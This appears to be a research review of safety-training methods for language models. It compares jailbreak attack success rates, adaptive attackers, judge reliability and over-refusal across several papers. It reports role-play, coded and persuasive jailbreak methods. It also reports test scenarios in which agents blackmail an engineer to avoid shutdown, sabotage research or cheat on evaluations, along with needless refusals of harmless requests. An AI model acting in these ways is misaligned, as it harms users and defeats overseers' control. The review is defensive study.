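A real attacker can reword a refused prompt and try again, but a fixed test set uses the same prompts however the model responds. Wang, Zhu and colleagues therefore also tested attacks that adapt to the target model, which they had not done in the first version. These attacks still succeeded 28% to 58% of the time against the best trained model in each setting.

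By comparison, the trained 8B model failed on only 10% of the harmful WildJailbreak prompts. The figures come from different tests, but the gap is large enough to show that a low failure rate on fixed prompts is a poor guide to how well a model resists a persistent attacker. A guideline learned from examples describes the disguises in those examples, and an adaptive attack can use different ones.

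The successful attacks could become seeds for another run, with new harmless prompts in the same style. Without them, the next guideline might classify the style itself as dangerous. SafeEvolve, by Mao and colleagues, also works in repeated rounds, using each trained agent's new failures to revise its safety prompt. For the small model Qwen3.5-4B, this reduced attack success from 2.37% to 0.79% on AgentDojo, a test that plants instructions in the material an agent works with. The share of ordinary tasks completed rose from 59.79% to 61.86%. Unlike SGASA's distilled models, these agents keep the safety prompt when they work, so a new rule can take effect before they are trained on it.

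### What the generated text contributes

To find out what the guideline adds to training, we need a control model trained in the same way on the same prompts, with a different guiding text or none. The closest SGASA comes to this is a baseline named after Self-Align, a method by Sun and colleagues. The original Self-Align gives the model 16 hand-written principles and five worked examples in which the assistant notes which principles apply before it answers. Sun and colleagues then train the model on its answers with the principles, examples and notes removed.

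Wang, Zhu and colleagues don't mention this guiding material when they describe their baseline. If the baseline ran without it, a win for SGASA would show that guided answers make better training data than unguided ones, but any sensible instruction might produce the same gain. Restoring the 16 principles would not make the comparison fair, because only some of them concern harm, while others cover topics such as numbers and outdated knowledge, and none was written from examples of disguised requests.

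*ThinkSafe* (Lee, Park and colleagues, 2026) tested a much simpler text, a short fixed instruction placed before every harmful training prompt. It told the model that the prompt was harmful and that it should refuse. The model answered harmless prompts without any instruction. A guard model removed unsafe answers, and the researchers fine-tuned the original model on the remaining prompts and answers, leaving out the instruction. The table gives the results for four Qwen3 models, with over-refusal measured on the harmless XSTest questions.

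| Model | Harmful answers, WildJailbreak: before | Harmful answers, WildJailbreak: after | Over-refusal: before | Over-refusal: after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-0.6B | 52.80% | 37.95% | 5.20% | 6.40% |
| Qwen3-1.7B | 51.10% | 29.20% | 1.20% | 2.00% |
| Qwen3-4B | 43.00% | 7.45% | 0.80% | 2.80% |
| Qwen3-8B | 38.35% | 7.35% | 0.40% | 1.20% |

On the 8B model, this removed about four fifths of the harmful answers. SGASA's distillation removed almost exactly the same proportion, reducing the rate of harmful answers from 51.4% to 10.0%. This is a reason to doubt that the safety gain requires a learned guideline. The comparison is indirect because the training prompts and judges differ, and the two projects report different failure rates on WildJailbreak even for the untrained Qwen3-8B.

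The over-refusal figures are even harder to compare because XSTest questions are short and plainly worded, while WildJailbreak's harmless prompts imitate the style of attacks. A model trained with the fixed instruction might refuse many more of the harmless WildJailbreak prompts. The instruction also reveals the label, as EOPSA's hints do. SGASA's guideline at least describes how to decide, which should matter most for harmless prompts that resemble attacks.

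Lee and colleagues also tested the method without a guiding text. They sampled five unguided answers to each prompt and kept the prompt only if all five were safe. On Qwen3-8B, the average of the three harmful-answer rates and the over-refusal rate was 19.6% before training, 21.3% after training on these answers, and 4.5% with the fixed instruction. Much of this failure is due to the filter, which mostly keeps prompts the model already handles well. If the model answers a prompt safely 60% of the time, all five answers will be safe only about 8% of the time, compared with 77% for a prompt it answers safely 95% of the time. A baseline without a guiding text is therefore easy to beat if it uses a filter like this one.

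A short instruction can fail when the harm is harder to notice. Yousaf and colleagues put a similar instruction before harmful requests to LLaVA-CoT, a model that reasons about images. Attack success fell from 55.6% to zero when the request was typed, but only from 70.1% to 51.5% when the words were inside a picture. The model skipped its usual reasoning on the typed requests, so the picture may not be the only cause of the difference. A longer guideline might be more useful in such cases, or when the model can't recognise a disguised request as harmful.

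A matched control for SGASA would train several copies of Qwen3-8B on the same 400 prompts and change only the text used to produce the answers. One copy could use the learned guideline, another OpenAI's policy, a third a short instruction that doesn't reveal the label, and a fourth no text. With a better text, more of the difficult prompts pass the filter, so that copy would train on harder examples. The developer could therefore run the comparison twice, first using only the prompts that pass with all four copies, then giving each copy every prompt that passes with its own text. The first run would measure whether the guideline produces better answers, and the second would also include the benefit of keeping prompts that the other texts lose.

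## Testing refusals on attacks unseen in training

SGASA's results showed that a model can do well on fixed harmful prompts and still be vulnerable to attacks that adapt to it. A good test should show whether a model has learned to recognise harm or only the ways harmful prompts were disguised in its training data.

### What to demand of a test

A developer should hold out whole types of attack from training, not just individual prompts, since a model trained on role-play prompts may refuse new ones because it recognises the style. Even a new type of attack may closely resemble earlier ones. *Adversarial Déjà Vu* (Dabas, Huynh and colleagues, 2026) found that combinations of a few skills from earlier attacks explain unseen attacks well. For example, a harmful technical request inside a story is a fairly weak test for a model that has trained on harmful requests set in fiction and on others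 in technical language. The paper also found that training on more kinds of skill, not just more data, is key to resisting new attacks.

The test also needs harmless requests in the same disguises, to catch a model that simply refuses all role play.

The judge should not be one that filtered the training data or rewarded answers during training, because the model may have learned from answers that exploit that judge's blind spots. People need to check even an independent judge. For *A Coin Flip for Safety* (2026), people labelled 6,642 answers that four models gave to plain harmful requests and to four kinds of attack. Four common judges, including Llama Guard 3, were on average only slightly more accurate than a coin flip. The answers were mostly difficult cases, because another judge had flagged all of them as harmful, while people considered 5,205 of them harmless.

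The paper recommends multiplying a reported attack success rate by the judge's precision, the share of flagged answers that are harmful. If a judge flags 40% of answers and half of those are harmful, the corrected rate is 20%. This removes false alarms but doesn't account for harmful answers the judge missed.

Finally, the attacker should be able to react to refusals and try again. Repeated attempts make the judge's errors matter more. If a judge wrongly flags 1% of harmless answers as harmful, and its errors are independent, 60 harmless answers to one request have a 45% chance of producing at least one false success. People should therefore check the answers that the judge counts as successful attacks.

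### Whether a refusal-trained model can refuse a new attack

The conference paper *Safety Reasoning with Guidelines* (Wang, Qin and colleagues, 2025) tests how models trained on hand-written guidelines respond to attacks they did not see in training. It first examines plain refusal training. The harmful requests used in training were openly worded, so every disguise in the test was new to the model.

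After training on the larger dataset, an 8-billion-parameter Llama model gave unsafe answers to only 3.5% of plainly worded harmful requests but to an average of 61.4% across four types of attack. For these figures, the model gave one answer per prompt, always choosing the most probable next token. Wang and colleagues then sampled several answers per prompt with some randomness and counted the attack as a failure if Llama Guard 3 labelled at least one answer safe. Average attack success fell to 37.6% with 8 answers and 18.4% with 64. They conclude that the model has the knowledge to refuse these attacks but doesn't use it reliably.

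The result is weaker evidence of knowledge than it seems. If each answer independently has a probability $q$ of getting a safe label, the probability of at least one safe label is

$$1-(1-q)^N$$

With $q = 0.05$ and $N = 64$, this is 96%. The few safe labels could come from real refusals, garbled answers or harmful answers that the judge missed. The experiment also used only harmful requests, so a model that refused at random in one answer out of twenty would seem to have the same knowledge.

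The measure is also the reverse of what matters in use, since an attacker who can ask 64 times needs only one unsafe answer. But the finding matters for training, because reinforcement learning can make occasional refusals more common but has nothing to reward if the model never refuses.

### The shortcut explanation

Wang and colleagues explain the failures using domain adaptation, the study of how a model trained on one kind of data performs on another. They use an informal version of a known bound:

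$$\epsilon_{\text{test}}(M_\theta) \le \epsilon_{\text{train}}(M_\theta) + d_{M_\theta}(p_{\text{train}}, p_{\text{test}}) + \lambda$$

- $M_\theta$ is the trained model, and $\epsilon_{\text{test}}$ is its error on the new attacks, measured here as attack success.
- $\epsilon_{\text{train}}$ is its error on the kind of request it trained on.
- $p_{\text{train}}$ and $p_{\text{test}}$ are the distributions of training and test requests. The divergence $d_{M_\theta}$ measures how differently the model represents them internally.
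- $\lambda$ is the error that remains because of the model's inherent limits.

The 8B model's error was 3.5% on plainly worded requests and 61.4% on new attacks. If the bound holds, the last two terms must add up to at least 57.9 percentage points. The argument is that $\lambda$ is small, because the model can sometimes refuse, so the divergence must be large. A model that has learned a shortcut, such as refusing when a request openly names a crime, may represent a disguised request much like a harmless one.

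Plots of the model's internal representations fit this account. Plain harmful requests formed a group separate from helpful ones, while disguised attacks overlapped with the helpful requests. After training on guided reasoning, almost all the attacks were separate from the helpful requests.

When the number of harmful examples rose from 800 to 5,000, the 8B model's error on plain requests fell from 7.5% to 3.5%, but its average error on the new attacks rose from 57.9% to 61.4%. The larger dataset also had proportionally more harmless examples, which may have contributed. The 70B model's average error on new attacks instead fell from 76.6% to 69.1%.

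None of this proves the explanation. Wang and colleagues did not calculate the divergence or $\lambda$, and a plot shows only part of a model's internal state. The bound is also only an upper limit on the error, so a large divergence allows a high error but doesn't guarantee one.

### Training the model to reason under guidelines

In Safety Reasoning with Guidelines (SRG), GPT-4o is given the guidelines in its prompt and writes its reasoning and an answer to each harmful request. Two judges filter the results, and the model learns from those that pass by context distillation. The system shows users the answer but hides the reasoning.

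The guidelines are a fixed text that describes how to think, unlike the specifications in deliberative alignment, which describe which kinds of request to refuse. The main version instructs the model to break the problem into steps, consider several approaches, and score the safety of its reasoning from 0 to 1. Before answering, the model must review those scores and adjust its answer to fit them.

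An experiment with the smaller dataset shows what each instruction adds:

| Training | Attack success, role-play templates | Attack success, supposed secret code |
|---|---|---|
| Plain refusals | 31.5% | 50.0% |
| Reasoning in steps | 30.0% | 2.5% |
| With safety scores | 11.0% | 2.0% |
| With the final check as well | 4.5% | 0.5% |

Reasoning alone nearly stopped the attack in which the user pretends to communicate in code, but hardly helped against role play. In one example, a prompt told the model to answer as two characters, one without rules. The model trained with safety scores gave its own reasoning a score of 0.0 and still wrote the harmful answer. After training with the final check, the model refused the same prompt.

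### Results on four unseen types of attack

The next table compares SRG with plain refusal training on the larger dataset. Each figure is the attack success rate for one answer per prompt.

| Type of prompt | Number of prompts | 8B, refusal training | 8B, SRG | 70B, refusal training | 70B, SRG |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain harmful requests | 200 | 3.5% | 0.0% | 1.5% | 0.0% |
| Role-play templates | 200 | 45.5% | 4.0% | 70.0% | 4.0% |
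| Supposed secret code | 200 | 58.0% | 0.0% | 94.5% | 0.0% |
| Questions put in the past tense | 100 | 50.0% | 17.0% | 40.0% | 19.0% |
| Persuasive scenarios | 50 | 92.0% | 44.0% | 72.0% | 38.0% |
| Average of the four attacks | | 61.4% | 16.3% | 69.1% | 15.3% |

SRG therefore reduced average attack success by 45.1 percentage points on the 8B model and 53.9 on the 70B model. Wang and colleagues give slightly larger reductions, 46.3 and 54.8 points, in the text of both the early and conference versions, but these don't match their table. The corrected gains are still large but uneven, since persuasive scenarios still worked about four times in ten.

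The baseline learned from bare refusals without reasoning, so this table can't separate the effect of the guidelines from the effect of learning to reason. A better comparison keeps the model that writes the training answers fixed and adds guidelines on matters such as the user's intent and the role the model should play. These additions cut the average success rate of attacks on the 8B model from 16.3% to 10.9% when GPT-4o wrote the answers, and from 51.9% to 23.3% when a 32-billion-parameter version of DeepSeek-R1 wrote them. The text of the guidelines seems to matter, especially when the model writing the answers is less reliable.

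However, the attacks were no longer entirely new to the people designing the guidelines. In the earlier version of the paper, Wang and colleagues had suggested that a guideline on historical context would reduce the success of past-tense questions, and that one on recognising intent would do the same for persuasive scenarios. The model hadn't trained on these attacks, but the researchers knew what it had got wrong. A new set of attacks, chosen after the guidelines were final, would give a fairer estimate.

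### An attacker that rewrites its prompts

Wang and colleagues also used a second model to attack the trained ones. For each of 50 harmful requests, the attacking model could try about 60 prompts, revising them in response to earlier answers. One success was enough to count against the trained model.

| Condition | 8B, refusal training | 8B, SRG | 70B, refusal training | 70B, SRG |
|---|---|---|---|---|
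| No guideline in the prompt | 96% | 68% | 94% | 58% |
| One new guideline in the prompt | 96% | 14% | 84% | 4% |

The new guideline is one sentence that tells the model to consider safety and ethics even in virtual situations. It had no effect on the 8B model trained on plain refusals, but a large effect on the one trained to reason. A developer could therefore respond to a new attack by adding a sentence to the prompt while preparing new training data.

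Wang and colleagues wrote the sentence after seeing that most successful attacks involved invented roles or scenarios, so the 14% figure is an estimate for a weakness they already knew about. They don't report whether the sentence makes the model refuse harmless fiction. A persistent attacker could also switch to a disguise that doesn't involve fiction.

### Two methods that do better on persuasive prompts

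Other defences train a model by acting on its internal representations. RR redirects the representations that lead to harmful answers, and LAT trains the model to behave safely even when its representations are disturbed. Wang and colleagues compared both with SRG, starting from Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a chat model that already had safety training.

| Model | Past-tense questions | Persuasive scenarios | XSTest score |
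|---|---|---|---|
| Original chat model | 21% | 32% | 95% |
| SRG | 6% | 26% | 92% |
| RR | 2% | 4% | 99% |
| LAT | 2% | 2% | 80% |

The first two columns show attack success rates, and a higher XSTest score means less over-refusal. On the 50 persuasive prompts, SRG gave 13 unsafe answers (26%), only three fewer than the original model. RR gave two and LAT gave one. LAT over-refused more, and RR's XSTest score is unreliable because its training data included XSTest.

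Combining SRG with RR reduced attack success to 3% on past-tense questions and 8% on persuasive scenarios. These rates were lower than the 13% and 12% for the researchers' reproduction of RR, but not lower than those for the published RR model in the table.

RR and LAT may also do well partly because these attacks don't target them. Wang, Qin and colleagues (2025), in *Lifelong Safety Alignment for Language Models*, trained an attacking model against RR. The attacker succeeded on 73% of requests against RR and 57% against LAT. Retraining the defending model on the successful attacks reduced the attacker's success rate to 7%. The attacks that still worked used fictional scenarios much less often, and used neutral technical wording and indirect questions more often. The experiment didn't include SRG, so it's unknown how SRG would compare against such an attacker.

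### The judge and the harmless requests

SRG's tests include held-out types of attack and an adaptive attacker, but they are weaker in the other two respects. Llama Guard 3 scored the attacks, but it had also screened the training requests and filtered the refusals. Wang and colleagues mention some human evaluation but report no rates from it. As a useful precaution, they showed the judge the original harmful request rather than the disguised version.

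Using the same judge for filtering and testing doesn't necessarily favour SRG, but the judge could miss the same kind of harmful answer both times. Feng and colleagues found that added refusals could mislead Llama Guard 3, although the 8B version, which was used to score SRG, was on average 7.5 percentage points less affected than the 1B version. For the later experiments with the trained attacker, Wang and colleagues added a second, larger judge to correct Llama Guard's mistakes.

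XSTest is the only over-refusal test for SRG, so we don't know whether the model would refuse a harmless role play or historical question.

### Drafting an answer before checking it

Reasoned Safety Alignment (ReSA), a method by Cao, Xu and colleagues (2026), is based on the idea that harm disguised in a request may still be visible in the answer. For example, if someone asks for a story about a thief with a sick child, a summary of the planned answer might read, "Describe the tool and the steps for opening the car's lock." The model writes this summary, checks it against safety policies, and then answers or refuses. The user sees only the answer or refusal.

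ReSA's training set has 80,426 examples. An uncensored model wrote the harmful drafts, a second model summarised them, and a third wrote the safety checks. For a harmful request, the third model received the policy for that category and was told that the summary violated it. As with EOPSA's hints, the model therefore had the verdict before it wrote the reasoning. The policies are fixed texts, so ReSA doesn't test generated guidelines either.

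ReSA's tests are stronger than SRG's in some ways. More than 29,000 of the training examples are harmless requests written like attacks, and Cao and colleagues used three judges. The table averages results for three types of attack that were not in the training data, two of which adapt to the model. The base model is Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. The first two judges give attack success rates, and the third, the StrongREJECT evaluator, gives an average harmfulness score out of 100.

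| Training | Llama Guard 3 | HarmBench classifier | StrongREJECT evaluator |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 46.3% | 32.3% | 40.0 |
| Fine-tuning on WildJailbreak | 24.5% | 15.8% | 16.0 |
| ReSA, supervised | 9.2% | 4.4% | 7.6 |
| ReSA, reinforcement learning | 0.2% | 0.4% | 1.4 |

ReSA used Llama Guard to filter its data and to supply the safety reward in reinforcement learning. Yet Llama Guard was stricter on the supervised model than the other two judges, and all three ranked the methods in the same order. The gains therefore don't seem to depend on using Llama Guard as the judge, though the exact rates do. For one adaptive attack whose type was in the training data, the success rate against the supervised model was 30.4% according to Llama Guard and 9.9% according to the HarmBench classifier. Both were among the judges that performed poorly in *A Coin Flip for Safety*, so their agreement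 on the ranking doesn't replace human checks.

Another result shows why a judge should see the undisguised request. Cao and colleagues used Llama Guard to block unsafe answers from the original model, giving it the disguised request because a real filter would have only that version. When they scored the resulting answers with Llama Guard again, but gave it the undisguised request, it labelled 21.9% of them unsafe.

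It is less clear that ReSA works because it drafts an answer first. For comparison, Cao and colleagues built their own version of deliberative alignment, which checks the request instead of a draft answer. They used the same requests and the same model to write the safety checks. The model trained this way gave safe answers to 84.7% and 95.5% of the attacks in two sets, compared with 89.8% and 96.8% for supervised ReSA. Both scored 97.2% on XSTest. Drafting seems to help, but by much less than ReSA's full gain over the original model.

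Drafting also puts harmful content into the model's hidden reasoning. The reinforcement learning version addresses this by rewarding safe drafts as well as safe answers. But a safe draft can't expose a harmful plan, so that version's improvement probably comes from something other than the final check.

That version also did worse on harmless requests written like attacks. With Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct as the base model, it refused 11.2% of them, compared with 1.6% after supervised training and 0.8% before it. The average over three tests of harmless requests doesn't show this increase, because over-refusal fell on the other two tests, which had more direct questions.

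## Testing on new principles and after further training

A test on new attacks keeps the rules the same and changes how a request is disguised. It doesn't show whether a model can follow a rule that wasn't in its training, such as a bank's policy on investment advice. It also doesn't show whether the model will behave well in a very different situation, or after its developer trains it further for another purpose.

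### Following principles absent from training

Bell, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment with Reflect-Reasoning*, trained five models to apply whatever principles are in the prompt. Each model drafts an answer, critiques the draft against the principles, decides whether to keep or revise it, and writes a final answer. They collected 157 principles that people had proposed for AI in general, for example that its answers should be friendly. They used 125 for training and kept 16 for the final test. Each training prompt came with a random selection from the 125, so a model couldn't succeed by learning one fixed list.

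The model first undergoes supervised fine-tuning on critiques and revisions that GPT-4.1 wrote. During reinforcement learning, a judge then compares the model's revision with its draft, and its draft with the untrained model's answer. Without the second comparison, the model could earn rewards by writing a bad draft and then fixing it.

Claude Opus 4.8 judged which of two answers followed the new principles better, and it preferred the trained models' answers in 82.5% to 94.7% of comparisons with the untrained models. The untrained models had the same principles in their system prompt (a developer's standing instructions, placed before the conversation). The next table uses a harder baseline, an untrained model prompted to go through the same steps of critique and revision. The finance and medicine tests use principles from professional ethics, a field absent from the training data.

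| Model | New principles | New principles, both models revised | Finance | Medicine |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Olmo-3-7B | 66.8% | 55.0% | 68.1% | 76.4% |
| Olmo-3.1-32B | 84.5% | 58.6% | 71.8% | 86.3% |
| Qwen-3.8-27B | 82.2% | 64.6% | 57.2% | 79.8% |
| Mistral-7B | 77.0% | 76.9% | 58.5% | 59.9% |
| Tulu-3-8B | 86.9% | 82.9% | 80.2% | 85.7% |

The trained models did better in every test, partly because they revise more often. In comparisons where both models revised, the two Olmo models' advantage was small enough to be due to chance. The judge may also slightly favour the trained models. In a check on answers from Tulu, the judge preferred the trained model in 91.3% of comparisons, while human majorities preferred it in 85.3%.

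Bell and colleagues also trained a copy of Olmo-3-7B by constitutional AI. When both models had the principles in their prompts, the judge preferred Reflect-Reasoning to this model in 77.1% of comparisons on general principles, 72.4% in medicine and 59.0% in finance. The constitutional AI model still benefited from having new principles in its prompt, since without them it lost 78.8% of comparisons in finance. Reflect-Reasoning used extra computation to write a draft and a critique, while the constitutional AI model answered directly, so the comparison doesn't isolate the benefit of training on varied principles.

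The training changed the content of refusals but hardly changed their number. The figures below combine all five models and all the test sets.

| Method | Refusals | Bare refusals | Refusals with an explanation based on a principle | Refusals with an alternative |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Principles in the system prompt | 3,224 | 18.1% | 80.6% | 66.4% |
| Prompted critique and revision | 3,175 | 14.3% | 84.1% | 72.5% |
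| Reflect-Reasoning | 3,179 | 7.5% | 91.4% | 91.1% |

These are better refusals, but the count doesn't measure whether the models refused the right requests. On HarmBench, a set of plainly harmful requests, the attack success rate with no principles in the prompt was 7.5% both before and after training. Reflect-Reasoning trains a model to use principles it is given, and the developer still has to supply principles that specify what to refuse.

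An earlier method, SAMI, used principles that a model wrote. In 2024, Fränken, Zelikman and colleagues, in *Self-Supervised Alignment with Mutual Information*, had a model write principles together with their opposites, such as "be concise" and "be lengthy". They mixed these into short constitutions, and the model in training answered each request $x$ under several of them. If $y_j$ is the answer it wrote under constitution $c_j$, training raises

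$$\frac{1}{2C}\sum_{j=1}^{C}\left[\log\frac{\pi(y_j \mid x, c_j)}{\frac{1}{C}\sum_k \pi(y_k \mid x, c_j)} + \log\frac{\pi(y_j \mid x, c_j)}{\frac{1}{C}\sum_k \pi(y_j \mid x, c_k)}\right]$$

where $\pi$ is the probability the model gives to an answer and $C$ is the number of constitutions. The second term compares the same answer under different constitutions. With two constitutions, it is zero for an answer that is equally likely under both, and log 2, or about 0.69, for an answer that is almost impossible under the other one. The model therefore learns to let the constitution affect its answer, without any labels for good and bad answers.

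A 70-billion-parameter Llama model trained with 15 principles did about as well on five new ones when writing summaries. With step-by-step reasoning, a judge preferred its summaries to the original model's in 68% of comparisons for the old principles and 67% for the new ones. But these principles were about style, such as talking like a pirate. The objective also rewards following a harmful principle as much as a harmless one, so it can't determine what a model should refuse.

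In a separate experiment with principles about being helpful and harmless, the original model explained how to pick a lock when asked, while the trained model said lock-picking was illegal in most places and suggested a locksmith. Nothing in the question implied a crime, so a person locked out of their own house would get a needless refusal.

*Self-CTRL* (2026) instead rewards agreement between the rules a model states and its behaviour. Agreement also improved for principles and request categories left out of training. However, the paper points out that a model would be perfectly consistent if it stated that it refuses every request and then refused them all.

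Bell et al. and Fränken et al. keep the principles in the prompt, while refusal training from guidelines removes them. A developer could still use their methods to produce a model that follows unfamiliar guidelines more closely, and then train on its answers.

Without the text of a new rule, a model can follow it only if it learned the rule some other way. *Stress-testing Alignment Midtraining* (Baines, Bostock and colleagues, 2026) tested whether documents can teach rules that later examples leave out. The models chose crews for fictional trading ships under a charter with seven clauses. They first trained on documents about the whole charter, then on examples that needed only five of the clauses. Models followed those five almost perfectly with or without the documents. For the other two, the documents raised the rate at which models followed them from 19% to 53% for GLM-4.5-Air, which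 has about 110 billion parameters, and from 26% to 37% for the smaller Gemma-3-27B. The gain was smaller when the documents only described the two clauses and didn't show anyone following them.

### From giving advice to resisting temptation

*Teaching Claude Why* (Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues, 2026), from Anthropic, tests whether training carries over to situations much further from the training data. Its scenarios tempt an AI agent to do harm on its own initiative. In one, the agent reads in company emails that an engineer is about to shut it down and is having an affair, which the agent could use for blackmail. Others give it a chance to sabotage research or frame someone for a crime. The agent passes if it declines to act, which is related to refusing a user's harmful request but isn't the same.

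The researchers first trained Claude Sonnet 4 on about 10,000 scenarios built like the test, keeping only answers in which the model resisted the temptation. They then used context distillation, adding an instruction to the prompt, for example to think carefully about the role of AI agents and respect established rules. The model resisted in both sets of answers, but in the second it more often gave ethical reasons for its choice.

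They also built a dataset called "difficult advice", in which the user faces the dilemma and the model only advises. Claude drafted each answer, then rewrote it with reference to the relevant section of Anthropic's constitution.

| Added training data | Harmful actions, average of three tests |
|---|---|
| None | 22% |
| Scenarios like the test, with good behaviour | 15% |
| The same kind of scenario, with better reasons | 3% |
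| A larger set of the above, about 85 million tokens | 1% |
| Difficult advice, 3 million tokens | About 1% |
| Difficult advice without the final rewrite | 19% |

Training on good behaviour alone helped little, even though the training scenarios closely resembled the test. Training on advice to users worked as well as the best matched data, with about 1/28 as many tokens. Without the final rewrite, the rate went almost back to where it started. Improving the user's messages made a difference of about one percentage point.

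The results don't completely isolate the effect of giving reasons. The added instruction also called for openness and respect for human decisions, and the rewrite could have improved an answer in several ways. The explanations were in the answers themselves because the researchers had turned off the separate chain of thought.

Kutasov and colleagues also trained models on documents about the constitution and on fictional stories about AIs that behave well. Together, the documents and stories reduced the blackmail rate from 65% to 19%, though the stories weren't about blackmail. Finally, they made their reinforcement learning data more varied by adding tool descriptions and more complicated system prompts to ordinary conversations containing harmful requests. The model never needed the tools, but its behaviour in the agent scenarios improved somewhat faster.

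The benefit of the documents lasted through later reinforcement learning, but that training rewarded harmless behaviour, so it pushed the model in the same direction as the documents. The researchers don't claim their methods would stop a model from learning to cheat if the rewards encouraged cheating.

### Resisting jailbreaks without training on them

Lowet and Kurzeja (2026), in *Constitutional Adapters*, used similar advice and stories to test resistance to jailbreaks. They first trained on harmful requests and jailbreaks, but this worked poorly against new attacks. They then had Claude Opus 5 write about 18,000 documents based on Anthropic's constitution, with no harmful requests, and a matching set based on a handbook about careful work that did not cover values.

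They trained a small adapter, a set of changes added to a model's parameters, on each set of documents. Subtracting one from the other removes what the two have in common, such as writing style:

$$W' = W + \alpha(\Delta_{\text{constitution}} - \Delta_{\text{control}})$$

Here $W$ stands for the original parameters, each $\Delta$ for an adapter's changes, and $\alpha$ for the strength of the combined adapter. The researchers trained the adapters on a base model, then added them, without further training, to the finished chat version of the same model.

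On Qwen3.5-4B, the combined adapter raised the share of attacks building up over several messages that the model resisted by about 30 percentage points. The constitution adapter alone raised it by about 15 points, and the control adapter made the model more vulnerable to single-message jailbreaks. The two sets of documents came from nearly identical procedures, so their content must matter.

On short single-message jailbreaks, a safety instruction in the system prompt worked about as well as the adapters. The instruction became less effective when the researchers put a long stretch of unrelated text between it and the attack, while the adapters remained effective. This is a reason to train a guideline into a model when conversations are long.

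The adapter also increased refusals of harmless requests by 10 to 18 points on XSTest and OR-Bench's hard set. The control adapter reduced these refusals, so part of the difference between the two adapters is a general shift towards or away from refusing. A developer can lower $\alpha$ to reduce needless refusals, but this also reduces protection. Adding an adapter to a finished model also differs from training the model further, because the later training can't affect the adapter.

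### When later training rewards the opposite

Later training can undo a learned rule with very little data. Baines and colleagues trained GLM-4.5-Air on 190 million tokens of documents about the shipping charter, then fine-tuned it on 8,192 examples in which following the charter and maximising profit led to the same choice. In tests where the two conflicted, the model followed the charter 90% of the time. Changing 164 of the examples, or 2%, to favour profit reduced this to 13%. The model still endorsed the charter about as much in conversation, so asking a model about its rules is a poor test of whether it still follows them.

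The setting is artificial, and the model had no strong reason to prefer either motive. Khursheed, Morris and Roger (2026), in *It's Just a Small Weapon*, came closer to refusal training. They taught gpt-oss-20b, an open-weight OpenAI model, a constitution with five rules, including to avoid harm, be honest and never cheat on an evaluation. The training consisted of documents about the constitution, context distillation, and reinforcement learning with a judge that checked answers against it. There were three versions of the constitution:

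- **Bare rules** gives the rules without a reason for following them.
- **Assigned rules** offers only the constitution's own authority as a reason to obey.
- **Value-grounded rules** justifies the remaining four through loyalty to America. The model should avoid harm, for example, because other countries won't use American AI unless they trust it.

The researchers then rewarded the models for breaking the rules. In one experiment, they rewarded full answers to harmful requests rewritten as mathematics problems, while the model still had to refuse the plain versions. The table shows the share of new requests of this kind that received a seriously harmful answer.

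| Model and reward | Before | After 60 steps | After 120 steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original gpt-oss-20b, rewarded for helpfulness | 8% | 82% | 92% |
| Constitution-trained, rewarded for helpfulness | 1.4% or less | 51–71% | 85–91% |
| Constitution-trained, with the constitution judge scoring all other requests | 1.4% or less | 16–32% | 57–73% |

Learning the constitution slowed the change but didn't prevent it. The slowdown didn't depend on the rule against harm. A model trained on the bare rules without that rule reached a rate of 58.7% after 60 steps, within the range for models trained with it. Putting the constitution back in the prompt afterwards lowered the rate but left most of the damage.

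The constitution-trained models seem to have recalled the rules even when they gave harmful answers. The reasoning before 92% of those answers included an argument that the rules didn't apply, for example because a shiv, a makeshift knife, was "just a small weapon". For the original model, the figure was 34%.

When training rewarded helpfulness, the three versions of the constitution gave similar results, averaging 55.0% to 64.3% after 60 steps. The model retained assigned rules better when the constitution judge scored only some of the requests. Each range below covers two or three repeated runs, also after 60 steps.

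| Requests scored by the constitution judge | Assigned rules | Value-grounded rules | Bare rules |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain requests only | 25–31% | 53–65% | 45–58% |
| Harmless mathematics versions only | 19–32% | 24–70% | 57–59% |

This may be a real advantage for a text that tells the model not to accept arguments for exceptions. But the researchers trained only one model on each constitution, and the advantage didn't appear consistently in their other tests.

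The second experiment rewarded models for cheating on programming tasks, then tested them on tasks that no honest solution could pass. On one set, the original model's cheating rate rose from 3% to 38%. After the same training, the rate was 52% for the model trained on assigned rules and 13% for the one trained on value-grounded rules, the reverse of their order on harmful requests. Khursheed and colleagues attribute the gap to variation between repeated runs, and they didn't test bare rules here. The earlier training still had some effect outside programming. Both constitution-trained models cheated about half as often as the original on short writing tasks with an exploitable grading rule.

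Training on harmless requests did less damage than training on the harmful mathematics problems. Harmful answers rose only to about the original model's starting rate, but this still cancelled most of the improvement from learning the constitution.

### Reasons or plain rules

Anthropic's 2026 constitution repeats a long-standing argument that models should be given reasons because rules "fail to anticipate every situation" (quoted in *AI Value Alignment for Evolving Social Norms*, 2026). Kutasov and colleagues' results seem to support this argument, while Khursheed and colleagues found that reasons made little difference, but the two projects varied different things.

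Kutasov and colleagues compared answers that explained a choice with answers that mostly just made it. Khursheed and colleagues compared constitutions that justified their rules with constitutions that didn't. In all three versions, the model reasoned about how the constitution in its prompt applied to each question, and was then trained on that reasoning. So even the model given rules without justifications had practice explaining its decisions, which helped most in Anthropic's experiment.

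The kind of reason also matters. America's reputation may be a motive for avoiding harm, but it doesn't help a model decide whether a particular request is harmful. For a story about a car thief, a more useful reason would be that the story works without a usable method for getting past the lock. Khursheed and colleagues didn't test any constitutions with reasons of this kind.

The later training also differed, since one project rewarded harmless behaviour and the other rule-breaking. Khursheed and colleagues used a single 20-billion-parameter model, whereas Anthropic used larger proprietary models and its own data. The results are compatible if explaining decisions helps a model handle new situations but can't preserve its behaviour when later training rewards the opposite. Only a direct comparison could confirm this.

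### What this means for per-query guidelines

The principles in these experiments were fixed or supplied in advance. Even SAMI's model-written principles applied to a whole set of requests. The final rewrite in *Teaching Claude Why* came closest to using a per-query guideline, because it used the section of the constitution relevant to each conversation. However, people at Anthropic had written that section, and a generated guideline might be less reliable.

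The benefit would carry over only if the guidelines gave the same reason for similar requests. If one guideline allows a crime story because it contains no usable method, and another forbids a similar story because it mentions theft, the model has no common principle to learn. The reason would also have to appear in the answer or the chain of thought, since the training example leaves out the guideline itself. The requests would have to vary enough that the model couldn't rely on a single format. Rewards in later training would also have to agree with the guidelines, because even a few contrary examples might undo their effect.

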